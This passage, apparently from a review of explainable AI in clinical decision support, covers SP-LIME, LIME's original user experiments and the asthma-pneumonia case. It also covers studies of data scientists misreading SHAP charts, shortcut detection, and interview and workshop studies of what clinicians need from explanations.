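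Averages also hide features that matter a lot to a few people. If a feature adds 0.40 to the risk of pregnant women, who make up 2% of patients, and nothing to anyone else's, its mean absolute attribution is 0.008. A chart of these averages would rank it below a feature that moves everyone's risk by 0.01, even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

Two patients in the readmission data each had a predicted risk of about 93%. The first had been an inpatient 40 times, and the top four reasons for the prediction were counts of past stays. For the second, the top six reasons were all drugs from the last hospital stay, most of them used in cancer treatment. The most predictive features across all patients were counts of recent visits, so a global ranking of features would explain the first patient's prediction much better than the second's.

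The same problem affects scans. If a hospital's mark appears in different corners of different X-rays, averaging the heat maps will blur it away. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) therefore studies how a model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image.

### How SP-LIME picks cases to read

An expert can avoid averages by reading individual explanations, but not thousands of them. SP-LIME, the second method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, picks a small set of cases that together include as many of the model's important features as possible. It first runs LIME on every available case. $W_{ij}$ is the size of the coefficient of feature $j$ for patient $i$, ignoring its sign, and is zero if the explanation leaves the feature out. The importance of feature $j$ across all $n$ patients is

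$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of patients $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not, so each feature counts only once.

Suppose there are four patients, a budget of two explanations, and every coefficient is 1. Angina appears in three of the patients' explanations, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. Age appears in two, so its importance is √2, or 1.41. Atrial fibrillation and kidney disease each appear in one, so each has an importance of 1.

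| Patient | Features in the explanation | Coverage alone | Coverage added after patient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angina, age | 3.15 | – |
| 2 | angina, age | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | atrial fibrillation, kidney disease | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | angina | 1.73 | 0 |

SP-LIME chooses patients greedily, adding at each step the one who increases coverage most. Patients 1 and 2 tie at first, and it takes patient 1. Patient 2 then adds nothing, so it picks patient 3 next, and the explanations for patients 1 and 3 cover all four features. Picking the two highest scores in the "alone" column would have shown the expert the same explanation twice. The greedy rule does not always find the best set, but it always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

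Because $W$ omits signs, SP-LIME, like a mean absolute attribution, cannot distinguish a feature that raises risk from one that lowers it. If atrial fibrillation raises one patient's risk and lowers another's, the second explanation adds no coverage, although it may be the one that would alarm a cardiologist. SP-LIME also does not favour patients for whom the model was wrong, so an expert should add some of these by hand.

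### The LIME paper's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people in 2016. The models were simple by today's standards, but the results shaped what people expected explanations could do.

In one experiment, crowd workers chose between two models trained on newsgroup posts to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The original model used coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. For the other model, the researchers had removed many such words from the training data. The original model scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test and the cleaned one 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages from elsewhere, the original scored only 57.3% and the cleaned model 69.0%, so choosing by the newsgroup test would have meant deploying the model that did worse on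 those pages.

The workers knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each looked at six documents, with up to six words of explanation for each model, and then chose the model they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at this, and better when SP-LIME picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random. But every version of the experiment included explanations, so the results do not show how well people would have chosen from the documents alone.

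In another experiment, workers marked words that the original model should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took each worker a total of about 11 minutes, the retrained models did much better on the web pages.

The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten of the 27 students trusted the model before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible reason for the predictions rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations,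 so some of the change may have come from the second look.

In all three experiments, people judged or improved a model, and no clinician had to decide what to do for a patient. The researchers did test trust in single predictions, but with simulated users programmed to recognise every untrustworthy feature in an explanation, which a doctor cannot do. The crowd workers succeeded because they knew about religion, not machine learning. In medicine, a clinician may be the best person to recognise a bad reason for a prediction, even when the decision is about the model.

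### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of these rules exposed a fault by showing that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they were treated aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to send such patients home, they would have lost the care that kept them alive.

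The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight for asthma.

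A readable model exposed the fault in this case, about two decades before LIME, and nobody looked inside the networks. The case is therefore better evidence for readable models than for explanations of unreadable ones, although writers on explanation, including Padmanabhan and colleagues, often describe it as a story about a black box.

Performance tests would not have revealed the fault, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care and their low predicted risk matched their outcomes. Even a calibration check on asthma patients alone would have looked good. The fault appears only when someone asks how the hospital will use the prediction. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. But it needs repair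 before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value and $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$. A person can view each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{jk}$ as a heat map. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was readable without performing worse.

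The model's curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. They showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s study had not noticed. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to a fault in the data. 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, staff had entered normal heart rates as zero.

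An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for such edits, which seven data scientists tried. But deleting the asthma term leaves in place related features, such as wheezing, that may carry part of the same pattern. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients without intensive care, which the expert cannot get from the data.

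Experts can also use additive models to check SHAP. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), if an additive model easily matches a black box's accuracy on a dataset, SHAP explanations for that dataset are generally trustworthy, and if it can't, experts should be wary of them. An additive model does match the black box on the pneumonia data. But when an additive model is equally accurate, a hospital has little reason to use the black box, and therefore little need for SHAP to explain it.

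### Data scientists misread the charts

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that people use these explanations mainly to decide whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. They need to understand the charts to do this.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Each had either SHAP charts or the curves of an additive model. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six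 problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. When asked what the score axis on a local explanation meant, 5.6% described it accurately and 55% did not understand it at all. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others, but rated it about equally ready for deployment. Overall, only 18% gave it a low rating for readiness. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious. Those who saw the additive model's curves read them more accurately, and with less mental effort, than others read the SHAP charts.

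A later experiment provides stronger evidence because it had a control group. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. The control group worked with ordinary code, while others also had explanation charts. Those with charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage more careful thought, did not help. The researchers suggest that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a chart supplies one quickly.

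Other recent studies have had similar results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI, found that explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident but no better at their task. *FINCH* (2025) includes a small study of a chart that shows the combined effects of features. All the participants had a lot of machine learning experience, but they all struggled with the part of the chart that showed interactions between features.

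These findings weaken the case for giving AI experts complicated displays and clinicians simple ones, since simpler displays helped the experts too. However, *Gamut*, which studied professional data scientists using an interactive tool for interpreting models, found that they already tailored explanations to particular audiences.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Even an expert who reads a chart correctly may not find a shortcut the model uses. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known faults. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto every pre-puberty hand X-ray in the training data. They then measured how often adding the tag to another X-ray switched the model's answer to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time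 and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. Other models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Attribution methods could detect a model's reliance on the tag if the researchers knew about the tag and explained an X-ray that had it. If they explained only X-rays without the tag, the explanations from faulty and normal models were too similar to show which models were faulty. This seriously limits the methods, because an expert who does not suspect the tag has no reason to look for images that contain it. Blur was harder to detect, even when the researchers knew about it. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

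Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds for deployment. None of the explanation methods helped participants detect a faulty model when they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Only one method helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

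This helps explain why the husky experiment went so well. The snow was visible in the pictures, the ten predictions included two telling mistakes, and 12 of the 27 students had mentioned snow or the background before they saw any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested other attribution methods, not LIME, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But LIME also highlights only what is in the image, so it can't reveal that a model relies on a tag the image lacks.

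Later work is divided. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, based on comparing models with and without a shortcut, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But an expert validating a single model usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, which suggests that the maps were tracing edges in the image rather than the model's reasoning.

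Researchers have tried to make the search less dependent on luck. One approach groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few recurring patterns instead of thousands of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings across a whole dataset. *RoentMod* artificially alters chest X-rays to see how a model's answer changes, without using heat maps. This is the most direct method because it tests the model itself, but somebody still has to think of what to alter.

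Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of detection methods, makes the same point. A doctor on the ward knows that pneumonia patients with asthma go straight to intensive care, but a data scientist may not. Clinicians therefore have a part in technical validation, for which they need to see the model-level displays that AI experts use.

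## How to find out what clinicians need from an explanation

Developers of explanation methods rarely consult the people who will read the explanations. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, of which almost 60% had no evaluation and only 8% had a qualitative evaluation involving experts in the field. Researchers who do consult clinicians mostly use interviews, scenario exercises and co-design, in which future users help to develop a system. These methods show what clinicians say they need, which may not be what improves their decisions.

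### What each method can show

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They chose interviews over a survey so that they could ask people to clarify their answers and explain their reasoning, and because they thought a survey too blunt for an idea as vague as explainability. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. Clinicians in both departments saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues.

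Ten interviews cannot show how common a view is, and these ten people already knew about machine learning in medicine. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. One question was whether it would be helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model. It is easy to say yes in an interview, but reading the extra information on a ward takes time.

The conclusions drawn from interviews also depend on the analyst's assumptions. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and listed the information that clinicians lacked. Eight months later, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* drew on the same interviews but criticised the assumption that more and better information would lead to safe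 use. It gave more weight to the clinicians' roles, their habits of experimenting with a system and the support their hospitals gave them.

A scenario exercise gives participants a specific case and often a screen to react to. Researchers may ask them to think aloud, saying what they are looking at and how they interpret it. Their comments are more specific than answers to general questions, but depend on which cases the researchers pick. If the model is right in every case, the researchers won't learn how clinicians react when it is wrong.

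Co-design takes longer, so participants can change their minds as the system takes shape. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. Of the 31 people they selected, 11 were health professionals, and the others included patients, software developers and medical students. In one workshop, participants sorted possible safeguards by importance, and 84% considered it essential to be able to ask for a human review of an automated decision. An explanation of the factors behind a decision came next, at 68%, tied with information about the training data and the model's confidence.

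The Geneva participants also rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in various uses. After a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do, they rated the same uses again. The average rating for each use changed by at most 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. This is some evidence that people don't ask for transparency merely because they misunderstand the technology, although a longer briefing might have had more effect. Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that such ratings are stated preferences and do not measure how people would rely on a system.

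### The Zurich study

Bienefeld and colleagues combined several of these methods while developing their system for predicting whether a patient would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia within the next 48 hours. The system, trained on 143 patients, had an AUC of 0.75.

The study began with a survey completed by 95 doctors and nurses, 89% of those invited. They watched a video about the planned system and read about a patient with ambiguous symptoms. They then described how they would assess this patient with and without the system, and what would help them trust it. Their average intention to use it was 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Gender, profession and years of experience together explained only 1.7% of the variation in intention. Clinicians who expected the system to be useful and easy to use were more inclined to use it, but none of them had tried it yet.

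Three clinicians and three developers then met for a 90-minute focus group, where the clinicians said they would have no time for elaborate analysis. So the developers built a prototype that gave a quick overview, with more detail for anyone who had time. It showed a combined risk of 0.8, the average of two scores. One score, 0.91, came from facts known at admission, such as age and the severity of the bleeding. The other, 0.72, came from blood tests repeated throughout the stay.

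The prototype explained both scores with SHAP values. A bar chart showed how much each admission fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. A heat map with one row per blood test showed how each test's effect on the risk changed over time. Pink meant that a result was raising the risk at that moment, and blue meant that it was lowering it. Users could open a graph of the actual results below the heat map.

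Seven clinicians thought aloud while using the prototype. One senior doctor looked at the bar chart and said, "That makes sense." The same doctor said of the heat map, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." For a past day when the risk had been high, the doctor wanted to know whether the team had ordered a scan and whether the patient had in fact developed ischaemia. The doctor also asked whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. The model could not predict this, because it had learned only correlations and its features did not include treatments.

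Bienefeld and colleagues concluded that Shapley values had not helped the clinicians. But the bar chart also used Shapley values, and the doctor had no trouble with it. The bar chart covered a handful of familiar facts, while the heat map showed nine blood tests changing over several days. The doctor may have objected to the amount of information, or to unfamiliar reasons, more than to Shapley values.

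The researchers identified three differences between developers and clinicians from the interviews. The most important was over the purpose of an explanation. Developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, but clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. They checked the result against the patient's history, scans and other test results, and if it was plausible, they could trust it without knowing how the model had reached it.

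The two groups also trusted different evidence. The developers relied on the data, because the model had selected the factors that predicted best. The clinicians treated the prediction as one piece of evidence and gave more weight to what they saw in the patient, such as an inability to move an arm. One junior doctor asked for a way to enter such findings so that the system could combine them with the other data.

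The third difference was that developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, while clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established medical knowledge. One junior doctor saw that a high white blood cell count was raising the predicted risk and suspected "a random correlation". A senior doctor was torn after noticing that creatinine kept appearing as a reason without any support in the literature, and asked, "But what if the machine was indeed correct?"

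Only four of the 112 participants were developers, and only one of those was a data scientist; the others were a product designer and two software engineers. All seven people who thought aloud in front of the prototype were clinicians, so the study does not show whether AI experts would have found the heat map easier. They might not have, given how badly the data scientists in the studies by Kaur and colleagues misread SHAP charts. The study also covers only one hospital and one system. The developers were building a model while the clinicians were thinking about treating patients, so the differences between the groups may come from their tasks rather than their professions.

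It also matters when clinicians are asked. At the start, the clinicians agreed with the developers that explanations were important. They found some of the explanations unhelpful only once they had a screen to use. A hospital that stopped after the survey would have concluded that its staff wanted explanations and might have installed the heat map.

### The UK regulator's workshops

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical software, held four workshops with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The data scientists trained three models to identify people at high risk of a heart attack, using 10,000 synthetic patients based on records from UK general practice. They presented each model's performance and its five most important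 features.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Specificity | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Top feature | angina | age | angina |
| Second | atrial fibrillation | angina | age |
| Third | rheumatoid arthritis | weight | atrial fibrillation |
| Fourth | chronic kidney disease | systolic blood pressure | chronic kidney disease |
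| Fifth | living in the North East | variation in systolic blood pressure | smoking |

The regulators concluded that a developer should compare several models before choosing one, and that clinicians should help check whether the top features fit medical knowledge. However, the models may differ less than the table suggests, because the data scientists measured importance differently for each one. They used odds ratios for the logistic regression, permutation importance for the neural network, and a measure of how much each feature helped the trees separate high-risk from low-risk patients for the random forest. Age was among the top two features of the other models but is missing from the logistic regression's list, possibly only because the odds ratio for one extra year of age is small.

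The data scientists then used LIME to explain the neural network's predictions for two patients, running it 20 times for each to check that the explanations were stable. They thought the resulting bar charts were simple, but the clinicians said it would take them a long time to work out how a combination of features had made a patient high-risk. More training in reading the charts would not have helped, because LIME's linear model has no term for combinations, so its bars can't show how features work together.

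The neural network predicted with 97% confidence that each of the two patients was at high risk. It was wrong about one of them, a patient over 75 who weighed more than 91.8 kg and had a history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. The working group considered these reasons clinically valid. Neither the confidence nor the explanation indicated that the prediction was wrong. The group was more worried about the opposite error, in which a model classifies a high-risk patient as low-risk with high confidence.

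The workshops also covered counterfactual explanations from the random forest. The original display showed paths through all of the forest's trees, and the group found it overwhelming. A simplified version was easier to read but still too slow for a busy clinic. Some of its suggestions were also useless. For example, to become low-risk, one patient would have had to get rid of angina and diabetes and become younger.

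The regulators wanted several things that mattered much less to the clinicians. They wanted to understand how each model worked overall, so they valued global explanations and preferred a simple model if it performed about as well as a complex one. They also wanted developers to document which groups of patients a model served badly. They had little interest in explanations of individual predictions, as long as clinicians could use those explanations safely.

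The clinicians were content to leave the technical details to others. They wanted to know how well the model performed overall and whether a regulator had approved it. Before first using it, they wanted a short briefing on the data and medical knowledge behind it. They valued local explanations, which made them trust a prediction more when the reasons matched what they knew. This fits the idea that people need explanations suited to the decision they are making. Regulators wanted much the same information as AI experts, and both groups make decisions about a model.

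### Eight clinicians and ten synthetic patients

Alattal and colleagues then ran a pilot study with eight practising clinicians who had not attended the workshops. The clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients, five at high risk of a heart attack and five at low risk. The neural network was right about four patients in each group. For each patient, the clinicians first read the medical history, made their own diagnosis and named the features that had influenced them most. They saw the model's diagnosis, its confidence and the explanations only after that.

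On their own, the clinicians were cautious. By majority vote, they correctly identified all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients, the one the model had wrongly classed as high-risk. The clinicians and the model disagreed about six patients, and the model was right about four and the clinicians about two.

After seeing the model's output, the clinicians changed their diagnosis to match it in five of the six cases. This made them more accurate overall, particularly for low-risk patients, but in one case they gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. Most had recognised that the patient was at high risk, and four had pointed to diabetes, slightly raised weight and erectile dysfunction, which can be an early sign of heart disease. The model classed the patient as low-risk because there was no history of angina, atrial fibrillation or chronic kidney disease.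 These are sensible reasons for a low risk. The regulators saw this change of diagnosis as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

If we count the six cases by majority vote, the clinicians went from six correct diagnoses out of ten to nine, compared with eight for the model alone. This is encouraging, but eight people and ten selected patients are too few to establish a benefit. The pilot also doesn't show that the explanations helped. The clinicians saw the diagnosis, the confidence and the explanations together, so the diagnosis alone might have had the same effect. Separating these effects requires a larger experiment with a group that sees no explanation.

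The comparison of reasons is also less reliable than it looks. Alattal and colleagues report that clinicians and the model generally agreed on the main risk factors, such as angina, age and diabetes. But they ran LIME ten times for each patient and counted any feature that reached the top three at least once as one of the model's main factors. This makes agreement more likely, because an unstable explanation adds more features to the model's list.

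All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, especially when the reasons matched their own knowledge. If the researchers had only interviewed them, the explanations would have seemed successful. The pilot revealed the mistake because it also recorded their diagnoses before and after.

### How clinicians differ from one another

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from several fields, including general practice, surgery and radiology, who compared a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of rules. They tended to prefer the bar chart, the kind of explanation that the UK clinicians found slow, because they could take it in at a glance. But some were suspicious of its simplicity, and one said that for a complex decision it was almost "not believable".

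Participants in the two studies had different tasks. Röber and colleagues used a toy example in a 30-minute interview, and several participants had seen such charts before. The UK clinicians considered how they would use the chart to assess a patient in a busy clinic. A chart can be easy to understand but hard to use for a decision, so a researcher who asks only whether clinicians like it may get a misleading answer.

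Time pressure explains some of the other differences. The clinicians in Toronto thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but the idea did not appeal to them for intensive care or the emergency department. Emergency staff mainly wanted help deciding which patient to see first. By contrast, one clinician interviewed by Mingels and colleagues had time to experiment. If an 80-year-old patient was unusually fit, this clinician would enter an age of 70 and see how the prediction changed. This is a quick way to explore a model, but it gives a prediction for a 70-year-old, which may not apply to a fit 80-year-old.

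The explanation clinicians need also depends on the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when the software recommends a bed than when it helps to diagnose a pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease. The participants preferred trends in measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure to facts such as length of stay, which they already knew to be a risk. Similarly, Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that even if age is important to a model, showing it is no use when the next step is the same for patients of every age.

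Researchers often report, sometimes on little evidence, that junior clinicians need explanations more than senior ones, who can rely on experience. Rahman and colleagues reach this conclusion and add that explanations matter less once a clinician has seen a system perform well. Only two of their 14 participants said that the need for explanations depended on experience. One of them was a senior nurse talking about junior staff, and only three of the 14 were junior. The interviews in Toronto provide a little more direct evidence. A junior clinician there gave less weight to a number without knowing what it was based on, whereas a senior one said of software in general that "the assumption is that somebody had already figured it out".

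Röber and colleagues, however, heard that senior clinicians were more reluctant to use new AI devices, and that younger ones who learn their profession alongside AI may become less critical of it. About a third of their participants said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested and approved, as with laboratory equipment. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), on HIV care, also found that clinicians' need for explanations varied. A single display for all clinicians may therefore suit some of them no better than the experts' chart does.

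Most of the clinicians and AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted clinicians to know which patients a model had been trained on, so that they could judge whether it suited the patient in front of them. On performance, the experts stressed metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result and how much weight to give it. One expert said that doctors know a higher AUC is better but may not realise that a model can predict well for some groups and badly for others. These interviews are a fairer comparison than the Zurich study because the groups were the same size. However, only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all of them worked in specialised hospitals and had some experience of AI.

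### When explanation methods disagree

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians react to conflicting explanations, using a system that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will deteriorate. For each of two patients, participants saw the top three reasons from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign at all. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

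The clinicians were not very concerned about these conflicts as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and were used to reaching the same conclusion from different evidence. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous reasons could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context could make them less certain.

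This finding is limited because the study included only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so it cannot show what happens when methods disagree about a false alarm. On a ward, clinicians must decide how much a conflict matters before anyone knows whether the alert is accurate. The participants were also looking at a desktop prototype with no patient waiting. Although they tolerated conflicts, AI experts still need to check explanations first, because a doctor who dismisses a conflict may also overlook an explanation that is wrong.

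### The danger of plausible reasons

Checking whether an explanation is clinically plausible is fast, uses knowledge that the model lacks, and can expose faults such as the pneumonia model's prediction of low risk for patients with asthma. But it helps a clinician recognise a wrong prediction only if wrong predictions tend to come with less plausible reasons than correct ones.

Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, of which 70 are correct and 30 are false. A doctor finds the reasons plausible for 90% of the correct alerts (63) and 80% of the false ones (24). An alert with plausible reasons is then correct 72% of the time (63 of 87), which is hardly better than the 70% for all alerts. If the doctor found the reasons plausible for only 30% of the false alerts, the figure would be 88% (63 of 72).

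Interviews cannot show which of these situations a hospital is in. The UK workshops give some reason to fear the first. If a model has learned the usual risk factors, its explanations will list them whether its prediction is right or wrong, as they did for the patient with the neural network's false alarm, so a reassuring explanation may do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations can create, even when the advice is wrong.

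Clinicians may also reject a correct prediction because its reasons are unfamiliar. If creatinine really did help to predict ischaemia, the doctors in Zurich would have had grounds to use it, but they could not tell whether the link was real or a coincidence. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis system whose alerts clinicians did not trust before patients developed symptoms. The alerts had to be delayed until then, which removed much of the benefit of an early warning.

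The clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues saw little value in a system that used the same variables as they did and merely repeated their reasoning. This seems to contradict the Zurich clinicians, who wanted the system to rely on established knowledge, but the two groups may have been answering different questions. A prediction that agrees with a doctor is easy to trust but often changes nothing, while a surprising one could be useful but needs stronger evidence. Clinicians' preferences don't show how often the surprising predictions are right.

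Researchers can investigate this by changing the cases in a scenario exercise to include both false alarms with plausible reasons and correct predictions with unfamiliar ones. Participants should not know in advance which is which. As in the UK pilot, clinicians should record their own judgement and reasons before they see the model's. If AI experts complete the same exercise with the same screens, researchers can also check whether the two groups need different explanations, which none of these studies tested directly.

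## How to present an explanation of one patient's prediction

LIME's raw output for the invented heart-attack patient is six numbers: three coefficients, a starting value, the linear model's prediction and R². An AI expert needs all six to check the explanation, but a doctor might add up the three coefficients and get a risk of 102%. Someone has to decide which numbers to show on a ward screen, in what form, and what else the doctor needs to see.

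### How many features to show

An explanation that names only two features can be too simple. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals, 12 of them cardiologists. A random forest had used seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The participants saw this prediction explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and an Anchor, which is a rule that gives conditions under which the model reaches its prediction. The rule named only two blood values, and ten of the 15 participants found it too simple. "I already knew that," one of them said. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first and ten ranked the Anchor last, although two liked the Anchor best. The explanations also differed in format, so we can't infer an ideal number of features from this study.

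Long explanations have problems too. *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* showed patients' medical histories as networks and marked the records that had influenced a prediction. The two longest histories got the worst feedback.

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out or combining features, as *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* describes for a model that predicts deaths in children's intensive care. According to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, clinicians prefer to see features grouped, with the largest contributions first. If the designer leaves features out of a SHAP chart, a final bar for "everything else" keeps the total correct.

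### Units and reference values

Percentages are confusing when they describe a change in another percentage. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained predictions from QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk in general practice. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, had a 31.9% risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer. According to the text explaining her prediction, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%".

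The figure of 30.793 for difficulty swallowing is in percentage points, so a patient with a 32% risk would have a risk of about 1% without the symptom. A doctor who read it as a relative increase would calculate the risk without the symptom as 24%. "32% with difficulty swallowing, 1% without it" is shorter and can be read only one way.

The same text listed six features, whose effects add up to 108 points, more than three times the patient's risk. The method behind it resets one feature at a time to a baseline value, so it counts an effect shared by two features twice. SHAP's contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The sum matters on a ward because the professionals in the review found decimals, negative values and outputs that did not sum to 100% confusing, and preferred risks as whole-number percentages.

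Reference values help a doctor judge a measurement, and participants in the study by Haas and colleagues asked for normal ranges on the SHAP chart. However, a normal range is different from the baseline an explanation uses. In the QCancer example, the baseline woman is a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker, so being 65 adds 29 points even though it is not abnormal. A display that shows both the normal range and the baseline has to label them separately.

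Units also vary between countries. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested two interfaces to a heart-disease model trained on American data. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care had to convert the cholesterol figure from mg/dl to mmol/L before using it. The same participant pointed out that general practitioners there have no access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible on a fluoroscopy scan, and redesigning the chart would not fix this.

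### Charts and sentences

Rago and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format. They recruited 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half compared them with a chart of what happens when each feature returns to its baseline value, and the other half compared them with a text version of that baseline chart.

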